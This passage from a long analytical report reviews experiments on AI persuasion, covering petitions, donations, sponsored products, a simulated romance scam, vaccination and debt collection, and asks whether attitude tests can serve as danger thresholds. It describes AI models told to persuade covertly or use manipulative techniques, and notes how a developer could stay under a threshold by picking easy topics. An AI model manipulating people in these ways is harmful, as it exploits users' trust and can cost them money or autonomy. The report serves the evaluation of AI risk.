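Participants may just be telling researchers what they want to hear. According to Nature Asia (2025), people in Lin and colleagues' experiments knew that the AI would try to persuade them, so they could have guessed which answer would count as success. Politeness may therefore have inflated the 13.9 points, but it doesn't explain well why the AI moved participants further than human debaters did. Politeness should benefit every persuader, and nobody told participants in the debating experiments whether they were talking to a human or an AI.

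Other evidence counts against this objection. *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots* (2026) reports an experiment with 1,500 people in which telling participants about a chatbot's persuasive intent reduced its effect. If people were simply obliging the researchers, making the aim more obvious should have increased the effect, although a warning can also provoke resistance that hides some of their wish to please. In *Brief chatbot interactions produce lasting changes in human moral values* (2026), 53 participants changed their moral ratings after talking to a persuasive chatbot, yet rated it about as convincing as the control chatbot. They might not have noticed the persuasion, but the sample is too small to show this. The debating experiments may be stronger evidence, because some of the AI's effect was still measurable months later, when participants had little reason to keep pretending.

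A second problem is that researchers pay participants for their attention, while voters can close the window and also hear from the other side. Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues acknowledge that it's unclear whether people would sustain long political discussions with AI outside a survey. Their participants could leave after two turns and still receive the full fee, yet stayed for seven on average, so money wasn't the only thing keeping them there. But they had already chosen to take a survey. Lin and colleagues accept that getting people who oppose a candidate to talk to the campaign's chatbot would be a major challenge.

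This objection is serious when predicting an election from these experiments, but less serious when setting a capability threshold, which concerns what a system can do when somebody listens. An evaluator can estimate separately how many people will listen. If a chatbot moves its listeners by 13 points but reaches only one voter in a hundred, average opinion moves by 0.13 points. The same chatbot could move average opinion much more inside a product that half the population uses.

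It is harder to say where on the scale danger begins. A 10-point threshold would be arbitrary, and results depend heavily on the topic. Lin and colleagues' chatbots moved people by 2 or 3 points in the US presidential race but by about 10 in Canada and Poland, so a developer could stay below a 5-point threshold by testing its model on famous candidates. Comparisons with existing campaigns point in different directions. Vargiu and Nai put the effect of political advertising on vote choice at less than one percentage point, which makes chatbots look alarming. But in *A Framework to Assess the Persuasion Risks Large Language Model Chatbots Pose* (2025), a chatbot was no more persuasive than a campaign video of 30 to 60 seconds.

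A regulator could deal with part of this by fixing the topics in advance and using a human benchmark, such as elite debaters, instead of a number of points. This would prevent developers from choosing easy tests and reduce the problem of polite participants. The AI systems in the debating experiments have already met that standard. But society has never treated debating champions as a severe danger, so beating them doesn't show that a system is dangerous enough to require safeguards.

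A good teacher might also cross the threshold. If people change their minds in proportion to the number of claims they hear, a chatbot that accurately explains the evidence on vaccines at length should score highly. Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues accept that persuasive AI could leave people better informed, and a referee of Lin and colleagues' paper suggested that readers might find the chatbots' polite and mostly accurate arguments "mildly reassuring".

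Evaluators could check accuracy as well as attitude change. In the most persuasive settings that Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues identified, 29.7% of claims were inaccurate, compared with 16% on average, so using both measures would distinguish some propagandists from some teachers. But arguments made from accurate claims "can still mislead by omission", as David Rand, a senior author of both the *Levers* study and the election study, points out in AIhub's *AI chatbots can effectively sway voters in either direction* (2026). For example, a lobbyist's chatbot could make many true claims for one side and none for the other.

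Testing the same system on both sides of a question would help show whether it persuades by reporting the evidence fairly. A teacher who does this should move people mainly towards the better-supported answer. Lin and colleagues' chatbots moved people towards whichever candidate the researchers had assigned, which suggests that their influence did not depend on one side having the better case. The test works best on factual questions, because on a question of values both sides may have good arguments, and a fair explainer could strengthen either view depending on which arguments the listener had not yet heard.

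## Does a change in attitude predict a change in action?

An attitude threshold would protect people against harmful actions only if the AI systems that change minds most also got the most people to act. Developers could then predict behavior from a cheap test of opinions. Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues looked for this link in their two petition experiments and found no evidence of it. If they are right, we can learn little from most existing research on AI persuasion about which systems are best at getting people to act.

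### The petition experiments

The researchers collected 17,950 responses from 14,779 UK adults, some of whom took part in both experiments. The procedure was similar each time:

1. Participants rated their support for a real petition, which the researchers picked at random from eight, and for the organisation behind it. The subjects included nuclear disarmament, electoral reform and the treatment of pigs on farms.
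2. They chatted with an AI model for about seven minutes. The researchers had told the model to persuade them to sign the petition without revealing that aim. About a fifth of participants, the control group, discussed a neutral subject such as recycling or antibiotics.
3. They rated the petition and the organisation again.
4. They could then sign the petition with their name and email address, or give up at any point.

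In every persuasive conversation, then, the model's goal was a signature rather than a change of opinion.

The first experiment, in September 2025, had 8,000 participants and five AI models. Each model was instructed to give facts about the petition's subject, give facts about the organisation, or follow a persuasion prompt drawn at random from 200. Participants could also donate part of a bonus of between 50p and £4, and click up to 100 times to earn the organisation 3p a click. At the end they could redirect the money to GiveWell, an independent charity evaluator.

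The second experiment, in March 2026, compared eight persuasion strategies using four models and 9,950 participants. About 1,000 people were in each strategy group and 2,000 were in the control group. Participants chose whether to sign the petition and whether 25p should go to the petition's organisation, to GiveWell or to neither.

| Action | First experiment | Second experiment |
|---|---|---|
| Signed the petition | +12.8 pp | +19.7 pp |
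| Kept or placed charity money with the organisation | +11.3 pp | +6.1 pp |
| Share of the bonus donated | +4.9 pp (about 8p) | – |
| Clicks, out of 100 | +2.3 | – |

All the figures are differences from the control group. The effect on clicking loses statistical significance without the petition on child poverty. The effects on signing are much more robust, and often larger than those in earlier experiments with other methods, including face-to-face canvassing. The researchers also changed the instructions and some of the petitions, so the rise from 12.8 to 19.7 doesn't show that AI became more persuasive in six months.

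Attitudes changed less than behaviour did. In the second experiment, support for the petition rose by 0.15 standard deviations, while signing rose by 19.7 percentage points. Signing is a yes-or-no outcome, so its standard deviation can't exceed 0.5. The effect on signing was therefore at least 0.197/0.5, or 0.39 standard deviations, more than twice the effect on support.

### Persuasion and mobilisation

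The eight strategies came from existing theories of what makes people act. The table orders them by their effect on signing.

| Instruction to the model | Effect on signing |
|---|---|
| Choose freely among all the strategies below | +23.7 pp |
| Help the person plan when, where and how to act | +21.2 pp |
| Lead the person from shared values to a stated intention and then a pledge | +20.6 pp |
| Arouse empathy and outrage; appeal to the person's identity; invoke future regret; or show that individual actions have results | Between 16.2 and 20.6 pp each |
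| Give facts and evidence about the issue | +16.2 pp |

Facts about the issue were among the best ways to change attitudes, as in the earlier experiments on claims and persuasion, but they were the least effective way to get signatures. Similarly, in the first experiment, facts about the petition's subject raised support by 0.20 standard deviations, compared with 0.07 for the randomly drawn prompts, but the two had almost the same effect on signing (12 and 13 points).

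Participants' reports of how much they had learned fit this pattern. Across the versions of the AI in the first experiment, average reported learning had a correlation of 0.87 with the effect on support and −0.15 with the effect on signing. The correlations in the second experiment were nearly identical, at 0.85 and −0.16.

Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues slightly overstate their case when they conclude that information drives attitudes but not behaviour. Conversations built on facts still raised signing by 16.2 points, though no more than other conversations did. The experiments can't show how much of that increase came from the facts, because the model was also trying to get a signature. Separating the two effects would take another group, in which the model presented the same facts but never mentioned signing.

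The strategies may have differed so little on signing because they all included this request. The conversations did differ in other ways. Participants who experienced the planning strategy, for example, reported more planning, and most of the other strategies also had the psychological effect their designers intended. Yet the best and worst strategies were only 7.5 points apart on signing, while the strategies' effects on support ranged from 0.02 to 0.25 standard deviations.

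The chatbots changed attitudes mostly among people who did not already support the petition, but increased signing mostly among those who did, meaning people who had rated it above 5 out of 7. Someone who moves from 2 to 4 on the scale has changed their mind a good deal but still has little reason to sign.

The researchers found that this difference was not explained by ceiling effects, which occur when strong supporters have no room on the scale to register a change. The analysis was exploratory, though, so the result needs a test planned in advance. If it holds up, an attitude test will miss much of the effect an AI system can have on an audience that already agrees with it.

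### How much does a correlation near zero rule out?

Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues plotted each version of the AI on a graph by its effect on support for the petition and its effect on signing it. The first experiment had 15 points (five models with three kinds of instruction each) and the second had eight, one for each strategy. If an attitude test were a good substitute for a test of action, the points would lie close to a rising line and the correlation, r, would be near 1. It was 0.05 in the first experiment and 0.18 in the second. The researchers had registered this analysis beforehand only for the second experiment.

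Both correlations are very imprecise. Thousands of people took part, but extra participants only make each point more accurate and don't add new ones. The usual way to calculate the uncertainty is to convert r to

z = ½ ln[(1 + r) / (1 − r)]

which has a standard error of about 1/√(n − 3), where n is the number of points. Going 1.96 standard errors either way and converting back gives these approximate 95% intervals:

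| | Points | Correlation | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| First experiment | 15 | 0.05 | −0.47 to 0.55 |
| Second experiment | 8 | 0.18 | −0.60 to 0.79 |
| Both, pooled | 23 | 0.09 | −0.37 to 0.51 |

The intervals are rough, partly because the 15 points share five models and so aren't fully independent, but they include very different possibilities. At a correlation of 0.51, effects on attitudes would account for about a quarter of the variation in effects on signing, which would make attitude tests a weak but useful guide. At −0.37, the versions that changed minds most would tend to get fewer signatures. The researchers use "uncorrelated" in their discussion heading, but their phrase "no evidence of a correlation" describes the result better.

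The versions of the AI system differed little in their effect on signing, which also makes it hard to tell whether attitude change predicts signing. If every version were equally good at getting signatures, any measured differences between them would be due to chance, and nothing could correlate with them. In the first experiment, about 430 people talked to each version, so each estimated effect on signing could easily be wrong by 4 points, while the kinds of instruction differed by only about 1.

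In the second experiment, signing differed between strategies by more than chance would usually produce (p = 0.002). A rough calculation from that test suggests that about 70% of the observed variation in signing was real and the rest was noise. That much noise would make a true correlation of 0.9 look like one of about 0.75, which is still inside that experiment's interval. The interval for the first experiment has a lower upper limit, but its signing effects may have contained much more noise.

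Two of the findings don't depend on fitting a line through a handful of points. The first is that factual information ranked low for its effect on signing, despite ranking high for its effect on attitudes. The second, which matters more for danger thresholds, is that every strategy raised signing by at least 16 percentage points, including some that produced no significant change in attitudes. A developer who measured only attitudes could have found no significant effect from a chatbot that got an extra one in six people to sign.

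### Do people with stronger attitudes act more?

"Attitudes predict behaviour" can be a claim about people, methods of persuasion or AI models, and evidence for one claim need not support the others. Most of the psychological research has been on the claim about people, that those who favour something are more likely to do it.

The American sociologist Richard LaPiere raised early doubts in 1934, when he described travelling across the United States with a Chinese couple at a time of widespread prejudice against Asians. Only one of the 251 hotels and restaurants they visited turned them away. Six months later LaPiere wrote to ask whether each place would accept Chinese guests, and 118 of the 128 that replied said no.

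The study compared survey answers with behaviour in the field, and it's easy to read too much into the results. The person who answered the letter may not have been the one who met the travellers, and the travellers had a white companion with them. Answering a letter about a whole group of people is also different from meeting two individuals at reception. Because almost every establishment behaved in the same way, the study couldn't show whether the more prejudiced ones were more likely to refuse. Similarly, we can't learn much about which attitudes matter from strategies that all produce similar numbers of signatures.

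Dockery and Bedeian (1989), in *Attitudes versus actions*, argue that readers have commonly misunderstood LaPiere, who was criticizing questionnaires. On their reading, a true attitude is a tendency to act in a certain way, and the gap was between that tendency and what a questionnaire measures. Sechrest (2010), in *Not all attitudes are created equal*, quotes a line from LaPiere that supports this, describing social attitudes, as researchers derive them, as "seldom more than a verbal response to a symbolic situation". A rating given to a survey company after a chat with an AI fits that description quite well.

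Later findings were more encouraging. Conner and Norman (2025), in *Attitudes, intentions and behavior change*, report an average correlation of 0.30 between attitudes and later behaviour across 426 tests. For intentions, the average was 0.42 across 465 tests. A correlation of 0.30 means that attitudes account for about 9% of the variation in behaviour. Controlling for past behaviour lowers the 0.30 figure to 0.14.

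How well an attitude predicts action depends heavily on which attitude researchers measure. Psychologists who want to predict behaviour usually ask about the behaviour itself, such as "my exercising regularly", whereas the petition researchers asked about support for the petition and the organisation. A person can admire a petition but think signing it is pointless. Feelings about an activity also predict behaviour better than judgements of its usefulness. Conner and Norman give correlations of 0.30 for attitudes about whether an activity is pleasant and 0.19 for attitudes about whether it is beneficial. Facts about an issue seem more likely to change judgements of usefulness, which may be one reason why they did less to increase signing.

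Even a much higher correlation between attitudes and actions would not validate an attitude threshold. A chatbot could get people to sign a petition without creating any new supporters, even if supporters were ten times as likely to sign as opponents.

### Do methods that change attitudes also change behaviour?

Experiments come closer to the evidence needed to set a threshold, because they show what happens to behaviour when someone deliberately changes what people think or intend. Webb and Sheeran (2006), in *Does changing behavioural intentions engender behavior change?*, combined 47 experiments that had changed intentions. On average, intentions changed by 0.66 standard deviations and behaviour by 0.36, a little over half as much. Conner and Norman report a similar analysis of 87 interventions, in which attitudes changed by 0.47 and behaviour by 0.38.

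So changing people's minds does tend to change their behaviour, but behaviour can also change in other ways. In 15 further experiments that Webb and Sheeran examined, intentions hardly changed (0.07), but behaviour changed by 0.20. The petition experiments had a larger effect on behaviour than on attitudes, the reverse of the usual order. That is easier to explain if the conversations got existing supporters to act than if they worked mainly by making people like the petition more.

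The older research also suggests that attitudes should be fairly closely linked to signing petitions. Webb and Sheeran found that changes in intention had more effect on behaviour when people had control over what they did, and less when habit was likely to govern it. Few people sign petitions out of habit, and nothing prevented participants from signing. Attitudes predicted signing only weakly even under these favourable conditions, which counts against using them to predict behaviour that is harder or more habitual.

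The best evidence for using attitude measures to choose between methods of persuasion comes from O'Keefe (2021), *Persuasive Message Pretesting Using Non-Behavioral Outcomes*, a review of 317 studies that compared different versions of a message, covering 22 kinds of variation. The relative effectiveness of the versions was "strikingly similar" whether researchers measured attitudes, intentions or behaviour, and intentions were an especially good guide to behaviour. Conner and Norman describe another review, of 702 studies, in which messages matched to the recipient's motives had nearly equal effects on attitudes (r = 0.21), intentions (0.19) and observed behaviour (0.18).

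Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues cite O'Keefe among research showing that effects on attitudes and behaviour "do not always correspond". That is fair but incomplete, because the main finding of O'Keefe's review is that they usually do correspond. The petition experiments therefore conflict with the review more than the citation suggests.

Part of the conflict may come from how little most messages differ in persuasiveness. *Message Design Choices Don't Make Much Difference to Persuasiveness* (O'Keefe and Hoeken, 2021) covers 1,149 studies of 30 variations, such as stories against plain statements or gains against losses, and reports that choosing one form over another usually had small effects. If two messages are almost equally persuasive, they will differ by close to zero on every measure, so the measures will appear to agree. The petition strategies differed widely in their effects on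 attitudes, so there was more room for the measures to disagree.

The choice of measure may also explain some of it. Conner and Norman report that, across the experiments Webb and Sheeran reviewed, larger changes in intention went with larger changes in behaviour, with a correlation of 0.57. That correlation is just above the top of the interval for the first petition experiment, but it concerns intentions rather than support for a cause. It also comes from very different interventions, while the petition strategies were all short chats with the same goal. An evaluator who can't measure behaviour would therefore do better to ask people whether they intend to take a specific action than what they think of the cause.

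A method that works in a survey may fail elsewhere. *Field testing the transferability of behavioural science knowledge on promoting vaccinations* (Saccardo, Dai and colleagues, 2024) examines this problem, and Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues cite it as another case in which effects on attitudes and behaviour may differ. People who decide during a survey to sign a petition can do so within a minute, but someone who decides to get vaccinated normally has to remember the decision and travel somewhere, so there are more points at which a change of mind can fail to lead to action.

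### Do more persuasive models get more people to act?

A developer deciding whether to release a model needs to know if a higher score for changing attitudes means a greater ability to change behaviour. The petition experiments barely address this. The 15 data points in the first experiment mix differences between models with differences between instructions, and the eight in the second compare only strategies. The first experiment tested five models and the second tested four, with broadly consistent effects. With five models, a correlation would have to exceed about 0.88 for researchers to distinguish it from zero.

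Attitude change may predict action better when comparing models than when comparing strategies. A chatbot that spends seven minutes on evidence has less time to help someone plan, but a more capable model could be better at both. In a similar comparison between AI and humans, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues found that AI outdid professional canvassers at both changing attitudes and raising donations.

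On the other hand, a new model may improve mainly by producing more facts per minute. That should raise its score for changing attitudes, but if the petition results are right, it would add few signatures. We don't know which of these effects is stronger, and the answer could change from one generation of models to the next.

Researchers could test this by giving many models the same instructions and measuring how much each model changes people's attitudes and actions. To have an 80% chance of detecting a true correlation of 0.5, they would need about 29 models, and somewhat more to allow for noise in each estimate. The largest experiments on attitudes have already compared 19 models.

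## How costly are the actions that AI has been shown to produce?

Signing a petition takes a minute and an email address. Victims of fraud and many of the other harms that worry regulators lose far more, so it matters how demanding an action researchers have seen AI produce. Experiments now cover small donations, shopping, vaccination and debt repayment, but there is less evidence for the more demanding actions.

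### Giving away part of a £1 bonus

The clearest result on money comes from the last experiment in which Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues compared AI with human experts. They gave 2,888 people a £1 bonus each and let them donate any part of it to Save the Children after a text conversation. Each person talked to Anthropic's model Claude Opus 4.6, to one of 18 professional canvassers, or to an AI that discussed a neutral topic. The canvassers earned £140 an hour and competed for cash prizes. They came from Appco UK, which had raised £824,297 for Save the Children from 22,583 donors between 2016 and 2023. The researchers told Claude to explain in concrete terms what individual donations achieve.

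Compared with the neutral chat, Claude raised the average donation by 21.3 percentage points of the bonus, or about 21p per person. The canvassers raised it by 6.6 points, or about 7p. The gap is well established, with a 95% interval of 11.3 to 18.1 points. The researchers' claim that AI is more than three times as effective is less certain, because the canvassers' own effect could be anywhere from 1.5 to 11.6 points.

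These figures are shares of money, so they can rise because more people give or because donors give more. Both happened here. Claude got 6.0 percentage points more people to give something than the canvassers did, and its donors gave 12.9 points more of their bonus. Suppose that 80 of every 100 people who talked to a canvasser gave an average of 60p, for a total of £48. With Claude, 86 people would then have given about 73p each, or nearly £63. The starting figures are invented, but adding the two reported differences to them reproduces the overall gap of about 15p per person. Only about £4 of the extra £15 comes from the six new donors, so a danger threshold that counted only how many people act would miss most of the increase.

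The £1 was about five minutes' pay for participants, who had only just received it. Appco's real donors gave an average of about £36.50 each. Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues call the behaviour "low-stakes". They detected neither effect when they offered the same people a new £1 months later.

### Decisions about policy, investment and health

Akbulut and colleagues at Google DeepMind ran nine experiments on three subjects in each of three countries. A chatbot running on Gemini 3 Pro argued for one side of a question, while the control group read one-sided cards. Participants then made two decisions, one that committed them only in principle and one that involved a bonus. The amounts below are for the US.

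| Subject | What the chatbot argued for | Commitment in principle | Commitment of money |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public policy | Supporting or opposing a national policy | Interest in signing a petition | Donating part of a $3 bonus to a non-profit |
| Finance | The safer or the riskier of two funds | Asking to see a financial adviser about the chosen strategy | Staking part of an extra $1 on that strategy |
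| Health | One of two food supplements | Asking to consult a health adviser about the supplement | Giving up part of a bonus for a trial lasting 3 to 7 days |

The non-profits, funds and supplements were all fictitious, and participants learned this only at the end. Since they believed the choices were real, their decisions still show what they would do with small sums. But an unknown charity lacks the reputation of Save the Children, and participants were not allowed to look up the fictitious ones.

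The researchers told one version of the chatbot to use manipulative techniques, and gave the other the same goal but told it not to deceive anyone. The table gives odds ratios for the first version compared with the cards, with 95% intervals. Where the interval includes 1, chance could explain the difference.

| Subject | Changed sides | Moved much further towards their existing side | Committed in principle | Committed money |
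|---|---|---|---|---|
| Public policy | 2.10 (1.64–2.69) | 1.46 (1.17–1.81) | 1.34 (1.13–1.58) | 1.25 (0.99–1.58) |
| Finance | 3.44 (2.63–4.51) | 4.76 (3.65–6.21) | 1.20 (0.96–1.49) | 1.52 (1.28–1.81) |
| Health | 1.42 (1.11–1.82) | 1.04 (0.82–1.32) | 1.07 (0.87–1.32) | 1.16 (0.87–1.53) |

On policy and health, the chatbot changed beliefs but had no clear effect on donations. In the policy experiments, 14.7% of participants donated after talking to it, compared with 12.1% after reading the cards. A small real effect seems more likely than none, because the other version of the chatbot produced almost the same share of donors (14.6%), and a rough calculation that combines the two versions gives a p-value of about 0.03.

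The chatbot may have raised so little money because it argued about the policy, and the researchers asked for a donation only afterwards. Claude argued for the donation itself, so the difference between the two experiments' results doesn't show that Claude is more persuasive than Gemini.

Petition interest could have risen because more people ended up on the chatbot's side, even if nobody became keener to sign. Participants saw a petition that matched their own final opinion, and the researchers counted their interest only if the petition also matched the chatbot's side.

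Finance is the exception, since 62.3% of participants staked money after talking to the chatbot, compared with 52.1% after reading the cards. But staking money required little sacrifice. Participants believed their stake would double, stay the same or halve, and if those results were equally likely, $1 would return about $1.17 on average. Someone who had gained confidence in their strategy could expect to profit.

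Akbulut and colleagues also used a language model to count manipulative cues, such as appeals to fear or guilt, in the policy conversations. At least one cue appeared in 30.3% of replies from the version told to manipulate and in 8.8% of replies from the other version. Yet the two versions did not differ significantly on any of the four policy outcomes. For example, 175 of 1,193 people donated after talking to the version told to manipulate, and 174 of 1,192 donated after talking to the other. Appeals to fear and guilt were associated with less belief change, and attacks on other groups with more. No cue was significantly associated with behaviour.

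Manipulation may still sometimes help. In the health experiments, the version told to manipulate got 55% of those who disagreed with it to change sides, compared with 41% for the other version. The judging model was unreliable on difficult cases, which could hide some associations. But a developer who measured danger by counting cues in the policy conversations would have rated one version more than three times as dangerous as the other, although both had the same effect on donations.

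### Shopping and simulated fraud

In *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations*, Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro (2026) tested whether AI could influence a choice between products. They asked 2,012 American e-book readers to choose one book to receive, after secretly marking a random fifth of the catalogue as sponsored. When a conventional search engine placed sponsored books near the top, 22.4% of participants picked one, compared with 61.2% when a chatbot actively promoted them. With a warning to participants and labels on the sponsored books, the chatbot figure was 55.5%, a drop that could be due to chance.

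Choosing a book cost participants nothing, so the researchers then offered them $1 in exchange for it. Between 30% and 39% kept their book, with no significant difference between the groups. Salvi and colleagues conclude that the chatbot created genuine conviction, because people kept the books it had promoted about as often as others kept theirs. The result could also mean that the chatbot changed which book people chose without making them value it more. About two-thirds of participants gave up their book for $1, although the average price in the catalogue was $7.40. In a pilot, almost everyone took the cash when offered $2.

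A shop would still profit from chatbot promotion. If about 35% of people keep whatever they choose, it would raise the share who leave with a sponsored book from about 8% to 21%. But the experiment shows only that a chatbot can redirect a choice someone is about to make, which is easier than getting them to spend money they had meant to keep.

Fraud usually requires the victim to act. *Love, Lies, and Language Models* (2025) reports a simulation in which 22 volunteers texted with a human and an AI for a week, without knowing that one of them was an AI. At the end, each partner asked the volunteer to install an app. 46% complied with the AI's request and 18% with the human's. That is a difference of six people, and the two partners recommended different apps, so the result is only suggestive. Fraudsters make similar requests, and installing software for a near-stranger carries some risk, but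 the app was harmless and the volunteers lost no money.

### Vaccination, debt and voting

Health studies have measured more costly actions. In *A vaccine chatbot intervention for parents to improve HPV vaccination uptake*, Hou, Wu and colleagues (2025) randomly assigned 180 school classes in China to either a chatbot that answered parents' questions or the usual health promotion. HPV is a virus that causes nearly all cervical cancer, and most Chinese families pay for the vaccine themselves, at $48 to $183 a dose. After two weeks, 7.1% of the 1,294 parents in the chatbot group had booked or obtained a vaccination for their daughter, compared with 1.8% of the 1,377 in the other group.

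Most of these parents had only booked an appointment. In the chatbot group, 75 parents had an appointment and 17 girls had received the vaccine, compared with 24 and one in the other group. Some of the other appointments presumably led to vaccinations later, but a booking is easier to cancel than a payment. Parents' stated willingness to vaccinate did not rise relative to the other group, so here too a measure of attitudes would have missed the effect on behaviour. The usual health promotion is a weaker comparison than a neutral chat, because an invitation to use any vaccine service might prompt some parents to book.

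Wang, Tsang and colleagues (2025), in *Effectiveness, Usability, and Acceptability of ChatGPT With Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, used receipts to check whether older people in Hong Kong had been vaccinated against flu. After three months, 15 of the 45 people with access to a chatbot had been vaccinated, compared with 8 of 55 in a comparison group. The vaccine was free or subsidised. The researchers did not assign people to the groups at random, so those who agreed to try the chatbot may already have been more willing to get vaccinated.

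AI did worse than humans at debt collection, which involves larger sums. Choi, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *How Good is AI at Twisting Arms?*, studied a Chinese lender that randomly assigned some late borrowers to AI callers for the first few days and others to human callers throughout. The average overdue payment was more than $160. By the fifth day of delinquency, the AI callers had collected 12 percentage points less of the money owed. Borrowers were 21 percentage points less likely to promise to pay on the first call they answered if the caller was an AI, and those who did promise an AI were less likely to keep their word.

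This experiment provides little evidence about current models because the AI followed a script in an obviously synthetic voice and the data come from 2021 to 2023. It also lacked a comparison group that received no calls, so the results show that the AI did worse than people, not that it had no effect. Choi and colleagues contrast their results with a 2019 study by Luo and colleagues, in which AI callers matched proficient humans at selling an attractive loan renewal. The AI's success fell by 80% when it disclosed at the start of the call that it was an AI. An AI may therefore be good at getting people to accept something they want but poor at getting them to make a sacrifice.

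Researchers don't seem to have randomly assigned people to talk to a chatbot and then checked whether they voted. Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues cite evidence that text messages affect voter behaviour, but human campaigners sent those messages. The election experiments by Lin and colleagues recorded only how people said they would vote.

### Comparing effects when base rates differ

The acts in these experiments differ in how many people would have done them anyway. The persuasion rate takes this into account by dividing the extra people who act by those who were not already going to act:

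persuasion rate = (share acting after persuasion − share acting without it) / (1 − share acting without it)

Imagine two chatbots that ask people for money. The first raises the share who give from 10% to 20%, and the second from 80% to 90%. Both have an effect of 10 percentage points and an odds ratio of 2.25, but their persuasion rates differ. The first persuaded 10 of the 90 people in every hundred who would not otherwise have given, a rate of 11%, while the second persuaded 10 of 20, a rate of 50%. If the two groups were otherwise alike, the second did something much harder, because the people who still refuse when 80% are giving are probably the most reluctant.

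The table applies the formula to the experiments above. For the investment, donation and supplement, it uses the chatbot that was told to manipulate.

| Act | Comparison group | AI group | Difference | Persuasion rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Choosing a sponsored book | 22.4% | 61.2% | 38.8 pp | 50% |
| Staking bonus money on an investment | 52.1% | 62.3% | 10.3 pp | 21% |
| Donating to a policy non-profit | 12.1% | 14.7% | 2.6 pp | 3% |
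| Giving up bonus money for a supplement | 9.7% | 11.0% | 1.3 pp | 1.5% |
| Booking or obtaining an HPV vaccination | 1.8% | 7.1% | 5.3 pp | 5.4% |
| Obtaining an HPV vaccination within two weeks | 0.1% | 1.3% | 1.2 pp | 1.2% |

Salvi and colleagues define "persuasion rate" more simply, as the share of people who chose a sponsored book, so they report 61.2% where the formula gives 50%. The rates aren't strictly comparable, because the comparison groups saw different things. The donation and supplement effects could be due to chance. The HPV figures include parents who may never have opened the chatbot. Hou and colleagues could confirm that 81% of the group used it, and if nobody else did, the rate of booking or vaccination among users would be about 6.6%.

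The formula assumes that persuasion discourages nobody from acting. If a chatbot persuades ten people to act and annoys five others into refusing, the calculation shows only the net gain of five.

A persuasion rate is more useful for judging a system's power than for judging the harm it does. If the two imaginary chatbots were collecting money for a fraud, each would create ten extra victims per hundred people, even though the first has a lower persuasion rate. OpenAI's old Critical level, which required a model to influence "almost anyone", amounts to a persuasion rate near 100% for an act against a person's interests. None of the experiments produced a rate close to that.

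### Why researchers can't test the most harmful acts

Researchers are not allowed to cause serious harm to the people they study. Akbulut and colleagues say that causing real harm in an experiment would be indefensible, citing the Belmont Report, a 1979 US statement of research ethics, so they treat small, apparent harms as an indicator of larger ones. The ethics board approved the fraud simulation on the condition that its risks were no greater than those of everyday online messaging. The researchers running the simulation screened volunteers for severe distress and reviewed the conversations twice a day.

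Under these rules, researchers can still study costly acts that benefit people, such as paying for a vaccine, and low-cost acts that might not, such as spending part of a bonus on a dubious supplement. They cannot study acts that are both costly and harmful, which are the ones a danger threshold for fraud or sabotage is meant to prevent. Researchers could ask people for their savings and stop just before the payment, but participants would still face the pressure and the distress of learning what they had nearly done.

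*Protecting people from harmful manipulation* (King, 2026) acknowledges that behaviour in DeepMind's experiments does not necessarily predict behaviour in the real world. It says the company is exploring ethical ways to test higher-stakes situations, such as conversations about deeply held beliefs. Such tests would target attitudes that are harder to change, but would not make the actions more costly.

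### Can we extrapolate to more costly acts?

People already hand over their savings to human fraudsters they know only through text messages. *Love, Lies, and Language Models* estimates that about 87% of the workforce in romance scams handles the repetitive text conversations that come before the final request for money. AI has done better than humans at small requests made by text. Most of the experiments used a single conversation lasting a few minutes, whereas a fraudster has weeks to build trust. In that respect, the experiments may understate what AI can do.

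A little evidence also suggests that the effect doesn't disappear when the stakes are larger. In the first petition experiment, Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues found that the AI raised donations by 8p on average, and by 12p among people with bonuses of £2 to £4. Even £4 is very little money, though.

Other results suggest that AI's influence weakens as the cost rises. Choi and colleagues found that, after the first weeks, AI callers fell furthest short of human callers when borrowers had low credit scores and so probably found it hardest to repay. People also have more reason to consult their family or change their minds when they have a lot to lose, and they may give up a bonus more easily than their savings. Fraudsters seem wary of using AI for the largest requests. Insiders interviewed for *Love, Lies, and Language Models* said that their gangs gave the final stage to experienced human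 specialists. That may reflect habit and the need to manage payments as well as doubts about AI's persuasiveness.

It is reasonable to expect current AI to get some people to take costly and harmful actions, since less skilled human persuaders already do. It is harder to say how many, because people giving an extra 21p from a £1 bonus is compatible with either one person in ten or one in ten thousand handing over £1,000.

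Researchers could reduce this uncertainty without harming anyone by varying the stakes within a single experiment. They could randomly give participants a bonus of £1, £10 or £100, have the same AI ask them to donate to the same charity, and measure how quickly the persuasion rate falls as the bonus grows. Giving £100 each to a thousand people would cost £100,000. The experiment would still involve only windfall money and a good cause, but evaluators could extrapolate from a measured trend instead of a single result at £1.

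## How long do the effects of AI persuasion last?

*Persuasion with Large Language Models* (2024), a survey of the research, found that nearly all experiments on AI persuasion measured opinions right after the conversation and that follow-ups were rare. Some of the follow-ups published since then found no visible decline in the effect after two weeks. In the longest, about six-sevenths of the effect had disappeared after a median of ten months.

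### Political opinions

In one experiment by Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, political conversations with GPT-4o moved participants' opinions by about 10 points. When the researchers surveyed participants again a month later, between 36% and 42% of that effect remained (about 4 points), depending on which of two chats they analysed.

David Rand gave the news agency AFP rounder figures for that study and for the election study by Lin and colleagues, reported in Free Malaysia Today's *Studies show AI chatbots can influence voters* (2025). He said around half of the effect remained after one month in Britain, which is a generous rounding, and a third in the United States. In the United States, the chatbots had moved the other candidate's supporters by 1.5 to 3.9 points, so very little would remain, about 0.5 to 1.3 points.

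In the longest follow-up, in September 2026, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues invited everyone who had taken part in the debating experiments to rate the same policies again, and 2,782 people did. The AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect from 7.3 to 0.4. The 95% interval for the AI runs from 0.4 to 3.3 points, so some of its effect remained, though possibly not much. The human persuaders' effect could have disappeared entirely. The researchers had not preregistered this follow-up.

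These figures mean that the AI kept 14% of its effect and the humans 5%, but they don't show that AI persuasion lasts better. If we treat the immediate effects as exact, the AI's retained share could be anywhere from 3% to 26%, and the humans' could be anything up to 26%. The AI's lead over the humans is better established, at 5.6 points on the day and 1.5 points (interval 0.5 to 2.4) months later.

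Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues saw no sign that the AI's effect faded faster, though they had a reason to expect it. Long, rapid messages may leave people little time to think of counterarguments, and attitudes that people form with less thought tend to fade sooner.

### False beliefs

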